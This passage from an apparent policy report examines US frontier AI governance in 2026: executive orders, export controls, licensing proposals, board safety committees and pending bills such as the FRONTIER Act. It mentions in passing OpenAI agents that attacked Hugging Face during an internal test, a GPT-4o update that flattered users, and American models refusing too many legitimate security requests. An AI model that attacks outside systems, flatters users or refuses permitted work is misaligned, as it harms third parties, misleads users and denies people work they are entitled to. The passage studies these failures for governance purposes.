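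O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared an earlier version of the order would weaken America's lead over China. The White House described the final version as a way to share "cutting-edge cyber models" and said it was not overseeing all new models. A companion chatbot that cannot hack would presumably fall outside the order.

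The administration said in August that it had finished the detailed framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly edited a draft.

Officials can raise concerns privately with the developer, which helps directors only if management passes the concerns on. A board can fix this itself by requiring management to submit every covered model and to send the government's findings, unedited, to the safety committee. The committee could also refuse to vote until the 30 days are over.

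The US government can also withdraw a model without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and took 18 days to lift them fully, after negotiations that the public could not follow. In a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators asked what standard the administration applies, whether a company can submit technical evidence and how it can appeal. They added that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration.

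The senators were right to ask. A drug company's directors know roughly what would lose them an approval and can make management avoid it, but Anthropic's directors had no published standard to work from. When officials' power is this unpredictable, a board has reason to stay on good terms with them, which may do nothing for safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute raised a similar worry about the June order, telling O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting.

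### Four proposals for something stronger

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is the best-known case for licensing. It starts from much the same difficulties that Schuett lists, such as dangerous capabilities that appear unexpectedly. The paper proposes safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that officials know what developers are building. The strongest option it discusses is requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one.

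A deployment licence would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test. A development licence might have, because a regulator could have set conditions on how OpenAI contained its agents. But a development licence would require officials to judge some models before anyone knew what they could do.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine approving AI the way medicines are approved. A company would have to run experiments that met minimum standards, and the government would use the results to decide whether it could sell the product. They doubt that simply copying the FDA would work. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can yet list the possible harms with any confidence. The risks can also spread beyond the user, and several companies may be involved between training a model and selling a service. Carpenter and Ezell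 recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

Defining the product is a serious problem, as the email assistant's missing API filter showed. The FDA partly addresses this by sorting changes to an approved drug according to how much they might affect its safety or quality. A major change needs approval first, a moderate one needs notice, and a minor one goes in an annual report. Under a similar system, someone would still have had to decide whether the GPT-4o update that flattered people was a major change. But an agency would have written the definition, and OpenAI could not have made that decision alone.

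*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The rules might apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a spending threshold would work better than one based on the computing power used to train a single model, because developers can now make models more capable in other ways. The rules could also cover what a company does before any release, including how it guards its model weights and uses its own models.

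This proposal fits the known failures best. The Hugging Face attack, the edits to Grok's prompt and Meta's rules on children were all failures in how a company worked, and a test of the underlying model would have missed at least the last two. The proposal also resembles bank supervision, so approval of senior managers would fit into it easily. Its main weakness is that a small company could build something dangerous cheaply and stay below the trigger. A company can also satisfy its supervisors and still sell a bad product, as Boeing did.

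*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) makes the proposal that involves boards most directly. It studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concludes that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board safety committee. This would need no new agency, and OpenAI's committee has already delayed two models. But a rule for startups would leave out Alphabet and Meta. Corporate law is also mostly state law, so a company that disliked the rule could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did for other reasons. Congress avoided that problem in 2002 by making stock exchanges require independent audit committees, but that requirement does not apply to private companies.

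At a company with a controlling shareholder, such as Musk or Zuckerberg, the law would also have to protect the committee's members from removal, as the FTC's order does for Meta's privacy committee. Otherwise the shareholder could comply by appointing three friends to the committee.

### Would licensing protect the public or the incumbents?

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI, and several people who worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford. The usual response is to apply the rules only above a high computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade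 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That threshold spares small companies for now, but as computing gets cheaper it will cover more of them each year unless somebody raises it.

Companies can also capture their auditors, who depend on them for fees. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal watchdog would report every year on how independent auditors are from the AI industry, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), but a report is a mild remedy for that dependence.

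Leading AI companies have proposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Such a body could recruit experts whom a government agency would struggle to hire. But the SEC oversees FINRA, and Rees thought that the nuclear industry's own inspectors had been effective partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if they failed. Without a government regulator able to step in, an AI industry regulator would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was meant to discipline.

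The objection about measurement is harder to answer. If nobody can measure a model's dangers well, an official approval may give directors false comfort and lead them to stop asking questions. But the FDA did not begin with modern clinical trials either. After a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety and wait 60 days, after which they could sell it unless the agency objected. Congress did not require positive approval, or proof that a drug worked, until 1962.

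The 1938 arrangement may suit AI better than the modern one. A compulsory wait, during which a regulator can object for stated reasons, relies less on the tests than full approval does. Directors would still get an outside opinion before the launch, and every large developer would have to wait.

Delay can do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, although critics pointed out that the decline had started earlier. In AI, the people who wait may include those defending computer systems. The senators wrote that the company attacked by OpenAI's models relied on a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. Rules that made American models scarcer or more likely to refuse requests could lead other customers to use Chinese models too.

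A short deadline limits the delay but creates a risk that the regulator will rush its decision. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. An AI regulator with a 30-day deadline would need the right to pause it when a developer submitted evidence late.

### Where Congress stands

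On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Warner's Secure AI Act, which he unveiled in July, would require a strict review but not a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding point out that developers would not need approval or have to fix what the testers found, and could launch even if the testing was unfinished. The minimum fine for refusing access would be $100,000 a day.

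The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but not developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, probably could not, since Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

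Other proposals come closer to requiring permission. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent auditors to verify a developer's safeguards before release, as MeriTalk reported in *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, a duty of care and an override of state AI laws.

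*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's law requires employees' safety reports to reach directors every quarter. Unless Congress copied that rule, boards could lose one of their few sources of information that management doesn't control. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not been released.

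Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump, who has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", can still veto bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. The leading ideas it lists are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules and a kill switch. The list does not include approval of senior executives or a compulsory board safety committee.
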